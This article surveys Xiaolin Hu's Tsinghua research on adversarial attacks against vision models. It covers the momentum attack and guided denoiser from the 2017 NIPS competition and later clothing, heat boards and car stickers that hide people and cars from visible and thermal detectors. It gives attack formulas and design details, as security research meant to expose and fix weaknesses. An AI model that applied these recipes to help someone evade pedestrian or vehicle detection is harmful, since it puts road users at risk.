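# Xiaolin Hu's research on adversarial attacks and the robustness of deep vision models

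## Who Xiaolin Hu is and what his group studies

Xiaolin Hu (胡晓林) is a professor in the Department of Computer Science and Technology at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He works on artificial neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most current AI, and on computational neuroscience, which models how brains process information. Much of his group's work concerns deep vision models, neural networks that classify images or find objects in them. Hu and his colleagues study how people can deliberately make these models fail, and how to make such failures rarer. They have developed clothing that hides its wearer from pedestrian detectors, stickers that hide a car from thermal cameras, and training methods meant to help models resist such objects.

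Hu earned his first two degrees in automotive engineering at Wuhan University of Technology, according to his biography in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, by Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026). He received his doctorate from the Chinese University of Hong Kong in 2007, came to Tsinghua as a postdoctoral researcher and joined the faculty in 2009. He became an associate professor in 2013 and was still listed as one in an older profile, Tsinghua University's *Xiaolin Hu* (2021). The department's English and Chinese pages, Tsinghua University's *Xiaolin Hu* and *胡晓林*, now list him as a full professor.

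On his current Tsinghua University page, Hu lists two interests. The first is adversarial attack and defence. He and his students build inputs that make deep learning models fail, to "expose the vulnerability and risk" of those models, and look for ways to make them more robust. The second is brain-inspired computing. Hu wants new kinds of model without the limits of current deep learning, which he says include vulnerability to attack, and for this he collaborates with neuroscientists who are tracing the wiring of the mouse brain. Listing adversarial work first may reflect a change of emphasis, since in Tsinghua University's *Hu, Xiaolin* (2019) he described his main interest as the intersection of deep learning and neuroscience.

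Human vision copes with alterations that defeat a neural network, so the brain may offer a way to make networks more robust. This hope links the two interests, but it has been hard to realize. Zhanhao Hu, a former doctoral student of Xiaolin Hu, writes in *My Research Journey Part 1* that he tried various biologically inspired designs and training methods, but none brought a significant gain against strong attacks. He barely published for more than two years. That is one researcher's experience, and Xiaolin Hu still lists the goal.

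### How to fool a vision model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or built to make a model give a wrong output. For example, a classifier may correctly label a photograph of a dog, then label it "toaster" after an attacker changes its pixel colours by amounts too small for a person to notice.

The shifts are not random. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe a very simple recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

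x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, and J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether a small increase or decrease in each pixel value would raise the loss. The attacker changes every value by the same amount, ε, in the direction that raises it. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has about 150,000 values. Each change has little effect alone, but the effects add up because they all raise the loss, whereas the effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel.

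In this method, ε is also the perturbation bound, the largest change a test allows to any pixel. Ordinary image files store each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255, so under a bound of 4/255 a value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. The organisers of the 2017 competition that first drew attention to the Tsinghua researchers in this field set bounds between 4 and 16 on that scale, according to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017).

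All of this describes a digital attack, in which the attacker controls the exact numbers that reach the model. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of a spammer who doctors an image file before posting it so that it gets past a spam filter. In a physical attack, the attacker can only change an object in the scene, and the model receives a camera image of it. Angle, distance and lighting alter the result, and the attacker cannot control them precisely. But no perturbation bound applies to a shirt, so the attacker can use any pattern that a printer can produce.

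### What a detector outputs, and how a person "disappears"

The physical work mostly targets object detectors. Unlike a classifier, which returns one label for a whole picture, a detector draws boxes around the objects in it and gives each box a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A driver-assistance system might receive "person, 0.92" and the corners of a box. The system's developers set a threshold, say 0.6, and the software discards every box that scores lower.

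The attacker exploits that threshold. If a printed pattern pulls the score for a pedestrian from 0.92 down to 0.4, the software drops the box, and the rest of the system carries on as though the road were empty. A human looking at the same picture would still see the person at once. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write the goal as an inequality in which the detector's score for the target must fall below the threshold q. Their optimisation program then adjusts the pattern step by step to push the score down.

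Researchers report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of targets that the detector misses at a stated threshold. The group has used different thresholds. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used 0.5 in the physical tests for *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues used 0.6, and the 2026 work on thermal clothing used 0.7. A person who scores 0.65 would count as detected in the first two studies but missed in the third. Because a higher threshold raises the attack success rate, percentages from different papers are not exactly comparable.

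Zhang and colleagues also required a box to overlap the true box around the person by more than half, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. They counted individual images taken from video, so someone "hidden" in 65% of images still gets a box in the other 35%. For digital tests they instead used average precision, which summarizes detection accuracy over all confidence thresholds and so avoids choosing a single one.

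Some detectors use images from thermal cameras, which record the thermal infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. A pedestrian shows up against a cooler street in these images even at night. An RGB-T detector uses a thermal image together with an ordinary color image ("RGB" stands for red, green and blue).

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully, including any added defence. An engineer with every file a camera maker ships could mount one. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and has to probe the model from outside or develop the attack on a substitute model.

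Adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, a property called transferability, so practising on a substitute can work. Someone without access to a car maker's detector might train a similar one, design a pattern that fools it, and hope the pattern also fools the original. Kurakin and colleagues report that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of examples transfer, depending on the models and the data. Designing a pattern against several models at once makes it more likely to transfer.

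In an oblivious attack, the attacker does not know that a defence is in place, but may know the underlying model perfectly well. This matters mainly for judging defences, since a developer who tests a new defence only on old attacks has tested it only against oblivious attackers. Zhang and colleagues measured the difference by using printed patches of growing size to attack a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside a detector. Average precision stayed above 60% when the patches were made without knowledge of the defence. It fell quickly against patches designed with the defence in mind, and once those were one and a half times the usual width, the defence made no significant difference.

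The most common defence in the research literature is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the model tends to learn to resist only the particular kind of change used in training. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors that had been trained on changes of at most 4/255 per pixel, whereas a shirt with a loud pattern changes fewer pixels but alters them by much more.

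### Who did what

Hu has worked since 2009 in TSAIL, a Tsinghua group directed by Bo Zhang and Jun Zhu, and the overlap makes it easy to credit him with too much. Six people from the department took part in the 2017 competition: Yinpeng Dong, Fangzhou Liao, Ming Liang, Tianyu Pang, Jun Zhu and Hu. Dong's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning* (2021), lists Jun Zhu as supervisor and Hu only as a member of the examining committee. Dong has been an assistant professor at Tsinghua's College of AI since February 2025, and the college's page *Yinpeng DONG* lists the momentum attack from the time of the competition as representative work. Credit for the attack side of the 2017 result therefore belongs at least as much to Jun Zhu's students as to Hu's. Liao was first author of the paper on the defence. Liao and Liang also published with Hu, but without Jun Zhu, on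 judging lung nodules in 2019.

Zhanhao Hu, who led the work on clothing textures, wrote his bachelor's thesis on brain-like "spiking" networks under Xiaolin Hu and completed a doctorate in 2023 under him and Bo Zhang. He says he turned to physical attacks in 2020 because digital ones were "sort of a 'toy setting'" that would not directly cause harm in the world. He is now a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, with the computer security researcher David Wagner, and works mostly on language models.

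Xiaopei Zhu led the infrared work. He received his doctorate from Tsinghua in 2024 and has stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher with Jun Zhu, who co-authored his most recent papers. Xiao Li led most of the defence papers and was in the Tsinghua department when the latest appeared in October 2025.

The dates below come from the papers and two bibliographies, dblp and ML Anthology's *Hu, Zhanhao*. In this field, the first author has usually done most of the work.

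| Year | Work | First author or team |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Digital attacks and a defence that won all three tracks of the NIPS competition | Dong, Liao, Liang, Pang, Jun Zhu, Xiaolin Hu |
| 2021 | A board of small light bulbs that fools thermal pedestrian detectors | Xiaopei Zhu |
| 2022 | Clothes with a repeating printed pattern, for visible-light cameras | Zhanhao Hu |
| 2022 | Clothes with insulating patches, for thermal cameras | Xiaopei Zhu |
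| 2023 | Clothes that pass for ordinary camouflage | Zhanhao Hu and Wenda Chu |
| 2024 | Stickers that hide a car from thermal detectors | Xiaopei Zhu |
| 2025 | PBCAT, adversarial training against physical attacks | Xiao Li |
| 2025 | One set of clothes that defeats nine defences | Wei Zhang |
| 2026 | Clothes that evade visible and thermal detection together | Xiaopei Zhu and Guanning Zeng |

### What the group claims

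The group's basic justification for building attacks is that they reveal risks, ideally before anyone relies on the model. Xiaolin Hu gives this reason on his university page. In their 2026 paper on visible and thermal detection, Xiaopei Zhu, Guanning Zeng, Zhanhao Hu, Jun Zhu and Xiaolin Hu apply it to the physical world and add that attacks can inspire new defences. The argument is reasonable as long as somebody acts on the findings. The group publishes code for some of its attacks, and a person who wants to evade a camera can download it as easily as a manufacturer can. Zhanhao Hu has become less enthusiastic about what attacks achieve. In *My Research Journey Part 1*, he writes that demonstrating real-world harm has not brought a solution closer and "just rings the alarm bell louder".

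In the chapter on the 2017 competition, Kurakin and colleagues make a much broader claim, warning that attackers could one day use similar weaknesses to take control of highly powerful AI systems. They call robustness "an important part of the AI safety problem". Hu is one of 23 authors, and the organisers came from Google Brain, so these statements are weak evidence of what he thinks. His own published views concern the security of vision models.

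Another recurring claim is that earlier physical tests understated the threat by using too few viewpoints. A patch on the front of a T-shirt does nothing once the wearer turns sideways, and a camera can be anywhere. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024), by Xiaopei Zhu, Yuqiu Liu, Zhanhao Hu, Jianmin Li and Xiaolin Hu, makes a version of this argument about thermal attacks. Earlier ones had mostly used flat patterns against pedestrian detection and so "may not fully manifest" the danger. In his *Research Summary*, Zhanhao Hu says the group was the first to propose attacking person detectors from multiple angles.

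The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) supports the diagnosis that a flat pattern drops out of the camera's view when the angle changes, and it presents clothing covered all over with the pattern as the solution. It also describes the wearer as invisible in any posture and from any camera position, which is too strong, at least for the later thermal clothing. When Zhu and colleagues measured that clothing, crossed arms cut the success rate by about 20 percentage points, and the effect faded quickly beyond eight metres.

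Wei Zhang, Zhanhao Hu, Xiao Li, Xiaopei Zhu and Xiaolin Hu make the same complaint about defences. Developers had tested theirs on small patches, and good results there may have given "a false sense of security". Li, Zhang and Xiaolin Hu also co-wrote *PBCAT* (2025) with others. It reports a large improvement in detection under one such clothing attack, so the group does not regard defence as hopeless.

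The most recent claim is that combining sensors does not by itself make a system safe. Engineers have had some reason to expect that it would, because a trick aimed at one sensor leaves the other working. Ink that confuses an ordinary camera hardly shows in a thermal image, and a patch of insulation carries no useful colour pattern. To attack both sensors, Zhu and colleagues made a garment with printed fabric in some places and thin aluminium film in others, and they report an average success rate of 71% in physical tests. That is enough to show that adding a second sensor does not guarantee safety, but the second sensor still makes the attacker's job harder, since cloth covered with film cannot carry the printed pattern.

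## The 2017 competition: digital attacks and defences put to the test

In 2017, before the work on clothing and car stickers, Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, organised a competition for NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Some teams wrote programs that alter image files to fool classifiers, and others wrote classifiers meant to withstand them. The organisers wanted to address a weakness in the research, which is that someone who proposes a defence usually also picks the attacks to test it with, and may miss the one that breaks it. Kurakin and colleagues argue that a contest between independent teams, all trying to win, comes much closer to real security conditions, though it doesn't prove that a defence is secure.

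### How the organisers ran it

The competition had three tracks. A non-targeted attack had to make a classifier give any wrong label, and a targeted attack had to make it give a wrong label the organisers had chosen. A defence had to label the altered images correctly. Teams submitted code, and the organisers ran 91 non-targeted and 65 targeted attacks on 5,000 secret images, then fed the results to 107 defences. For each batch of 100 images, they drew a perturbation bound at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, and clipped any change that exceeded it. The attack programs could not query the defences.

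A defence earned a point for every image it labelled correctly, and an attack earned one each time it fooled a defence. The final score was the share of possible points earned. The organisers left out opponents that crashed or ran out of time on any image. Judging by the raw totals they published, 145 attacks and 105 defences counted. The Tsinghua team, which entered as TSAIL, came first in every track.

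| Track | Tsinghua team | Runner-up | Organisers' best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 0.953 | 0.924 | 0.773 |
| Non-targeted attack | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.346 |
| Targeted attack | 0.402 | 0.369 | 0.200 |

The non-targeted win was a close thing, a margin of about 2,500 successes out of 525,000 attempts. The other two were clearer.

### The momentum attack

The fast gradient sign method changes the image in one big step, but the direction that raises the loss at the original image may no longer raise it 16 colour levels away. A plain iterative method instead takes ten small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. The resulting images almost always fool the model they were designed on, but they fool other models less often than single-step images do.

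*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* shows the trade-off between fooling the attacked model and fooling other models. The team made adversarial images for a classifier called Inception v3, with a perturbation bound of 16/255. One big step fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of images, and ten small steps fooled it on all of them. But on Inception v4, a related classifier not used to make the images, the success rate fell from 28.2% with one step to 22.8% with ten.

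The team's explanation is that the iterative method overfits. Different classifiers draw similar boundaries between labels, which is why adversarial examples transfer at all, but each also has odd pockets where it alone goes wrong. A search that follows the latest gradient at every step easily gets stuck in such a pocket. The remedy is to keep a running total of past gradients, called momentum, and to step in the direction of the total:

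g_new = μ · g_old + ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₁

x_new = x_old + α · sign(g_new)

The first line divides the current gradient by the sum of its absolute values and adds the result to the old total g. The division keeps a step with unusually large gradients from dominating the others. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept. At μ = 0 this is the plain iterative method, and the team got the best transfer at around μ = 1, where every past gradient counts in full. The step size α is the perturbation bound divided by the number of steps, so with a bound of 16 and ten steps, each step changes each pixel value by 1.6.

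One pixel value might have normalised gradients of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.5 over three steps. In practice, these gradients are far smaller, but only their signs and relative sizes matter. In this simplified example, both methods get the same gradients.

| Step | Gradient | Plain method moves | Running total, μ = 1 | Momentum method moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | up | 0.6 | up |
| 2 | −0.2 | down | 0.4 | up |
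| 3 | 0.5 | up | 0.9 | up |

The plain method moves backwards at the second step and ends 1.6 levels above the original value, while the momentum method never reverses and ends 4.8 levels above it. A brief reversal in the gradient may well be specific to the model under attack, whereas a direction that recurs is more likely to matter to other models too.

With momentum, the images made for Inception v3 still fooled it every time, and their success rate on Inception v4 rose to 48.8%. The team also measured the angle between successive changes and found that the direction was steadier. But they mention another possible explanation, which is that steady steps add up to a larger total change even though no pixel exceeds the bound, as in the pixel example. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*.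 On a standard measure of how far a set of images departs from the originals, the plain method scored 11.7 and momentum scored 30.3. Part of the gain may therefore come from altering the image more.

The team's second technique was to attack several models at once. The program averages the models' logits, the raw scores a classifier gives each label before converting them to probabilities, and applies the momentum method to the average. An image that fools all the models probably exploits a weakness they share. Images made by attacking three other classifiers together fooled Inception v3 87.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for images made with the plain iterative method on the same three. Adversarially trained models were more resistant, but the combined attack still fooled them on 23% to 40% of images.

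For the non-targeted track, the team attacked eight public models together, four of them adversarially trained. Several rival defences used the same public models. The runner-up defence, for example, added random resizing and padding before one of the eight. The attackers did not know the defences, but they had often developed their attack against the network inside, so the contest was not fully a black-box test.

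This probably matters even more for the targeted score of 0.402. The Tsinghua team reported that its targeted examples did not transfer at all, so it aimed them at widely used models. The third-placed team also found that its targeted attacks on one model almost never produced the chosen label on another. Making an unknown classifier output a specific wrong label was much harder than causing it to make any error.

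### The guided denoiser

The team's defence put a second neural network, a denoiser, in front of the classifier. The denoiser estimates the adversarial noise an attacker has added to an image and subtracts it. Training it requires pairs of clean and doctored images and a measure of how far the denoised image is from the clean one. The natural choice is to compare them pixel by pixel.

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) found in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* that removing adversarial noise at the pixel level works poorly as a defence. On images attacked at a bound of 16/255, their pixel denoiser removed more than half of the noise, but the classifier did no better than before. To find out why, they compared the classifier's internal signals for clean and denoised images, layer by layer. The leftover noise was small at the first layer but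 grew at each one after that, and by the last it disturbed the signals almost as much as the full attack. They call this growth error amplification. Random noise grew much less. An attacker chooses the noise so that its effects add up inside the network, and apparently even a remnant of it keeps that property.

Their solution was to stop caring about pixels. They ran both the clean image x and the denoised image x̂ through the classifier and trained the denoiser to shrink the difference between the classifier's own signals at a high layer l:

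L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖

The logit-guided version uses the logits as f_l, while the feature-guided version uses the output of the last convolutional layer, a little earlier in the network. Neither version changes the classifier.

The table gives accuracy at a bound of 16/255. Ensemble adversarial training, the strongest competing method at the time, trains a classifier on adversarial examples made for that classifier and for several other models. The quotation marks around "white-box" are explained below.

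| Defence | Clean images | "White-box" attacks | Black-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Pixel denoiser | 75.3% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Logit-guided denoiser | 76.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |

The guided denoiser lowered accuracy on clean images by half a percentage point. It was trained on adversarial versions of 30,000 photographs, while the rival method needed 1.2 million. It also worked with a classifier it had not been trained with, and on kinds of object missing from its training images. One weakness of the test is that both attacks in the "white-box" set also appeared in the training set, though on different photographs.

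The name "denoiser" is slightly misleading, because the denoiser's output was further from the clean photograph, pixel by pixel, than the attacked image had been. It removed some of the attacker's noise but also added changes of its own that pushed the classifier back towards the right answer.

For the competition, the team used the feature-guided version. They trained one denoiser for each of four classifiers and averaged the four sets of logits. The entry was about twice as fast as the next-fastest of the top five.

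### When the attacker knows about the denoiser

Liao and colleagues made their "white-box" images by attacking the classifier without the denoiser. They admit in a footnote that, by the usual definition, these are oblivious attacks. The 69.2% is therefore weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who has a copy of the whole system.

Such an attacker needs no new technique. The denoiser and the classifier are both neural networks, so in sequence they form one longer network, and the attacker can compute gradients through both. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, did this with the team's published code and a standard iterative attack. At a bound of 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%. They could also make the system output any label they chose, every time.

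Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues at DeepMind reached the same result at an even tighter bound in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). At 2/255, the denoiser kept 75% accuracy against images made without it, but 0% when they attacked the denoiser and classifier together. Random resizing and padding, which placed second in the competition, fell from 36% to about 1%. The exception was an adversarially trained classifier, which kept about 47% accuracy on a dataset of smaller images, and a different kind of attack did not push it lower. A defence could therefore do reasonably well on this kind of test, so the denoiser's complete failure does count against it.

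Liao and colleagues thought white-box attacks, in which the attacker has a copy of the model, were less likely in practice, and that defending against black-box attacks was more useful. The organisers, Kurakin and colleagues, accepted that denoising fails once the attacker knows about it, but said it can be effective in the black-box case and cited the winning entry as proof. Uesato and colleagues also credited it with real progress against black-box attacks.

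Athalye and Carlini reply that a serious attacker will expect a defence and try to get around it. Even in a black-box attack, the attacker may know what kind of defence is in place and lack only its exact parameters. They add that, in their experience, defences that fail white-box attacks tend to fail black-box ones too. A year later, they took a stricter position in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), written with Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow, two of the competition's organisers, among others. They see "no justification" for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence, and they allow a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract, like an encryption key. A denoiser inside a camera sold to the public would hardly qualify, since a buyer could take the device apart and the maker would have to train and ship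 a new denoiser. A company that runs the classifier on its own servers is in a better position unless someone steals the files.

### Average and worst-case scores

The competition ranked defences by their average score across all attacks, most of which were not very effective. With 145 attacks, a defence could fail on every image from one of them and lose only 0.7 percentage points. A real attacker would use only that attack, so after the contest the organisers calculated a worst-case score for each defence, which was its accuracy against the attack that was most effective against it.

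| Defence entry | Rank | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL (Tsinghua) | 1 | 0.953 | 0.118 |
| iyswim | 2 | 0.924 | 0.252 |
| Anil Thomas | 3 | 0.915 | 0.267 |
| erko | 4 | 0.912 | 0.292 |
| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 0.911 | 0.068 |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 0.872 | 0.536 |

One attack made the winning defence mislabel 88% of the images, and these errors were about 13% of all the mistakes the defence made. The organisers do not say which attack it was, and it could conceivably have been one of the Tsinghua team's own. If it came from anyone else, someone without access to the denoiser defeated it, much as Athalye and Carlini would have predicted.

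The defence with the best worst-case score, 0.536, placed 24th. Even this score overstates the defence's robustness, since it covers only the attacks submitted by October 2017. Ranking the non-targeted attacks by their worst case also changes their order. The Tsinghua attack succeeded on 13.6% of images against the defence that resisted it best, while the runner-up, by Sangxia Huang, succeeded on 34.1% against the defence that resisted it best.

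Whether the average or the worst-case result matters more depends on the use. An average over many mediocre attackers may be a fair guide for a website that filters spam images, which can tolerate a few getting through, but it is a poor guide where one failure can kill someone. Carlini and colleagues argue that worst-case testing is useful in such cases even if no one ever attacks the system. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases, whereas a determined attacker searches for it.

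The evidence that the denoiser resists black-box attacks has since weakened. Researchers still use it as a test defence, and in December 2025 Tao and colleagues tested it against images made to fool a different, undefended classifier, at a perturbation bound of 8/255. The plain iterative method got past the denoiser 5.2% of the time, and the 2017 momentum attack did so 16.9% of the time. The best newer attack succeeded 48.1% of the time, without any knowledge of the denoiser.

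### The momentum attack since 2017

The momentum attack has had a more lasting influence than the denoiser, mainly as a basis for new attacks and a baseline for comparing them. Tao and colleagues list about a dozen attacks derived from it. In their tests, images made to fool one small classifier also fooled Inception v3 on 20.6% of attempts with the plain iterative method, 36.8% with momentum and 64.5% with their own best variant. The 2017 version alone is therefore now a weak test of a defence.

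They also tried the momentum method on multimodal models, which take in both images and text. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, answered 47.3% of questions about a set of pictures correctly before the attack and 20.9% after. The plain iterative method, started from a random point, lowered its accuracy to 22.1%, so momentum added very little. That makes sense, because these attacks were white-box and did not have to transfer to another model.

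Tsinghua University's page on Yinpeng Dong says that the momentum paper from the competition has more than 3,600 citations, that it serves as a benchmark on platforms from Google, OpenAI and IBM, and that OpenAI used "this work" to evaluate its o1 model. Only the page itself supports the first two claims. On the third, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports tests of a variant of o1 on images that Dong and others had optimised in 2023 to fool Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. OpenAI did therefore use Dong's work, but it used this later image set rather than the momentum paper.

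The OpenAI researchers tested whether a model is harder to fool when it reasons for longer. Longer reasoning did help on these images, but the researchers had also given the model special prompting, which they avoided in their non-image tests. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) compares OpenAI's figures for o1 with results for adversarially trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 on the same images. The LLaVA models were more robust than o1, even when o1 had extra time to reason. The comparison is rough, because the LLaVA models only described each picture and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then turned the description into a label.

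## Physical trials: hiding people and cars from detectors

In the 2017 competition, classifiers received the altered images directly as files. Xiaolin Hu's group then turned to objects in front of a camera and ran into practical obstacles that do not arise in digital attacks. The group designed most of its trials to remove one of these obstacles.

### Patterns made of heat

Anyone who wants to fool an ordinary camera can print a pattern. A thermal camera records temperature, and a printed sheet has much the same temperature all over. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, therefore built their pattern from small heat sources on a hand-held board. They measured how one source looks to a thermal camera and found that its brightness falls off from the centre in a bell curve, known as a Gaussian:

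g(x, y) = s · exp(−[(x − p_x)² + (y − p_y)²] / 2σ²)

The peak brightness s and the width σ came from the measurement, so only the position (p_x, p_y) of each spot had to be chosen. A program pasted a simulated board onto thermal photographs of pedestrians, ran the detector YOLOv3 on them, and moved the spots in directions that lowered its confidence. It also varied the board's angle and brightness at random so the arrangement would not depend on one exact view. The group's later attacks all use some version of this random variation.

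Limiting the attack to patterns that can exist physically made it weaker. In simulation, the board of heat spots cut average precision by 64.12%, compared with 74.57% for an attack that could change every pixel freely. A blank board cut it by 29.69%, presumably because it covers part of the body.

In the physical trial, actors walked the same route with the adversarial board, with a blank board and with no board, always within 45 degrees of facing the camera. In 20 videos, the adversarial board cut average precision by 34.48%, about half its effect in simulation. The blank board cut it by 14.91%, so holding up any board of that size could produce over 40% of the physical effect.

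### Cloth that works from every side

A board or a patch works only when it faces the camera. Covering a shirt with copies of a patch does not fully solve this, because the camera often captures halves of neighbouring copies rather than a whole one. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested the effect with an earlier team's patch in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*. The whole patch reduced the average precision of the detector YOLOv2 from 1.0 to 0.352, while random pieces of a cloth tiled with the patch reduced it only to 0.827.

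Their solution was a tile that wraps round at its edges, like an old video game in which a character leaves the screen on the right and reappears on the left. At each step, the program cuts a window from a random place in the tile. If the window runs over an edge, it continues from the opposite one. The program then adjusts the tile to reduce

average of f(M(x, G(c(z))))

where z is the tile, c is the random cut, G turns the cut into a coloured pattern, M pastes the pattern onto a photograph x with random creases and lighting, and f is the detector's confidence. A further term keeps the pattern smooth. Since the cut can fall anywhere, including across a join, every piece has to work without its neighbours. A tailor can then repeat the tile over as much cloth as a garment needs.

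The tile z is a grid of numbers that is turned into a pattern by G, a network the team had already trained to produce adversarial patches. G applies the same operation at every position, so the same numbers yield the same pattern anywhere on the cloth. Random pieces of the finished texture reduced average precision to 0.362, nearly as low as with the intact patch. When the team applied the wrap-round method directly to pixels, without G, average precision fell only to 0.664.

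In the physical trial, three people turned slowly in front of a camera, usually 2 m away, once indoors and once outdoors. The team took 32 frames from each video, or 192 per garment, and averaged the attack success rate over nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Each row below is for a T-shirt designed against the detector named in that row.

| Detector | Random colours | Adversarial texture |
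|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 8.7% | 74.3% |
| YOLOv3 | 0% | 70.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 93.0% |
| Mask R-CNN | 0% | 85.5% |

The YOLOv3 figure overstates how well the shirt would work in practice. The team halved the size of the images before feeding them to that detector, which someone wearing the shirt past a stranger's camera could not do. They resized the images because the pattern probably worked best on people who appear at a certain size.

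Larger garments worked better, with a success rate of 89% for a dress and 29% for a skirt. Distance was a more serious limit. The rate for the YOLOv2 T-shirt fell from 79% at 1.6 m to 26% at 7 m. The detector in a car approaching at normal speed would probably have picked up the wearer long before the pattern took effect. In 2024 the group worked on patterns meant to evade detectors at all distances, which is difficult because fine detail blurs at long range.

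The clothes also transferred poorly to detectors they weren't designed for, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge ("the transferability is not very good"). Those designed for YOLOv2 never hid anyone from Faster R-CNN or Mask R-CNN. Those designed for Faster R-CNN hid people from the closely related Mask R-CNN in 85% of frames, but from YOLOv3 in only 24%.

### Natural-looking clothes, and what counts as hidden

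The 2022 texture was loud enough to draw stares. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, aimed for something that passes for ordinary camouflage, with a few colours in irregular blobs. They scattered control points for each colour over the cloth, and each spot on the cloth takes the colour of the nearest point. Under that rule, colours flip abruptly when a point moves, which gives a program no gradient to follow. They therefore replaced it with a probability:

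p_k(x) ∝ Σ_j exp(−‖x − b_kj‖ / α)

A spot x is more likely to take colour k the closer it lies to that colour's control points b_kj. A small α makes the choice nearly certain, as in the original rule. The program can now move the control points gradually and keep the changes that lower the detector's confidence.

The team also switched from pasting flat patches onto photographs to dressing a 3D model of a person in the pattern and rendering it from all sides. Creases were hard to imitate because a garment's pattern lies flat in separate pieces, as in sewing, so two spots that touch on the body can be far apart on the flat layout. Stretching that layout to imitate a crease can put colours from the back of a shirt on its sleeves. The team therefore made a second layout that keeps neighbouring spots together, and distorted that one instead.

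In a trial with three actors and 192 frames per outfit, the clothes hid the actors from Faster R-CNN in 85.94% of frames. Clothes designed without the simulated creases and movement hid them in 19.27%, and random camouflage in 0%. When 93 people rated pictures of T-shirts for naturalness from 1 to 7, the adversarial one scored 4.89, compared with 5.05 and 6.08 for two ordinary ones.

Hu and colleagues also found a problem with how researchers, including their own group, had counted successful attacks. Tests usually count a person as missed unless a predicted box overlaps the true one by at least half. But a detector that draws a far larger box has still detected the person, and emergency braking hardly requires an exact outline. They therefore recalculated the success rates of simulated attacks on Faster R-CNN using looser overlap rules.

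| Overlap needed to count as detected | 2022 texture | 2023 camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.98% | 99.52% |
| 0.3 | 87.05% | 99.40% |
| 0.1 | 21.73% | 99.21% |
| 0.01 | 1.44% | 95.18% |

Much of the earlier texture's apparent success came from counting badly placed boxes as missed detections. The 2023 team used an overlap threshold of 0.1 in its own physical trial, but the later trials on thermal cameras, described below, went back to 0.5. Some of the people and cars counted as hidden in those later trials may therefore have had a rough box around them.

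### Infrared clothing and car stickers

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, adapted the repeating texture to thermal cameras by using insulation instead of ink. Their clothing cut YOLOv3's average precision by 64.6% in physical tests. The controls show convincingly that most of this effect came from the arrangement of the insulation rather than from simply hiding body heat. A fully insulated garment, which blocks more heat, cut average precision by only 22.8%, and a random pattern of insulation cut it by 28.3%.

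That garment looked odd and took seven people 15 days to make. In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues described thermal clothing with the insulation hidden inside an ordinary-looking coat. It hid wearers from the detector YOLOv9 in 80% of images indoors and 77% outdoors, compared with 27% and 23% for randomly placed insulation. The clothing is less effective in weather above about 30°C, because the insulated areas come close to body temperature and the pattern fades.

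A car is a harder target than a person because its temperature is uneven, with a hot engine and cooler panels. In their 2024 study, Zhu and colleagues used stickers to change how strongly parts of a car's surface radiate heat, without changing their temperature. The stickers hid two real cars from a thermal version of Faster R-CNN in 91.49% of images, while randomly shaped stickers did so in 6.21%. Both cars were the same model, filmed in parking lots on a sunny day, so it is unclear how well the stickers would work in traffic or rain.

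### Two sensors at once

Adding a thermal camera to an ordinary one looked like a good defence, and earlier attempts to fool both at once had clear limits. Some used flat patches that worked only within about 30 degrees of head-on. Another team laid special transparent films over printed cloth, but the films blocked 30% of the light and dulled the print.

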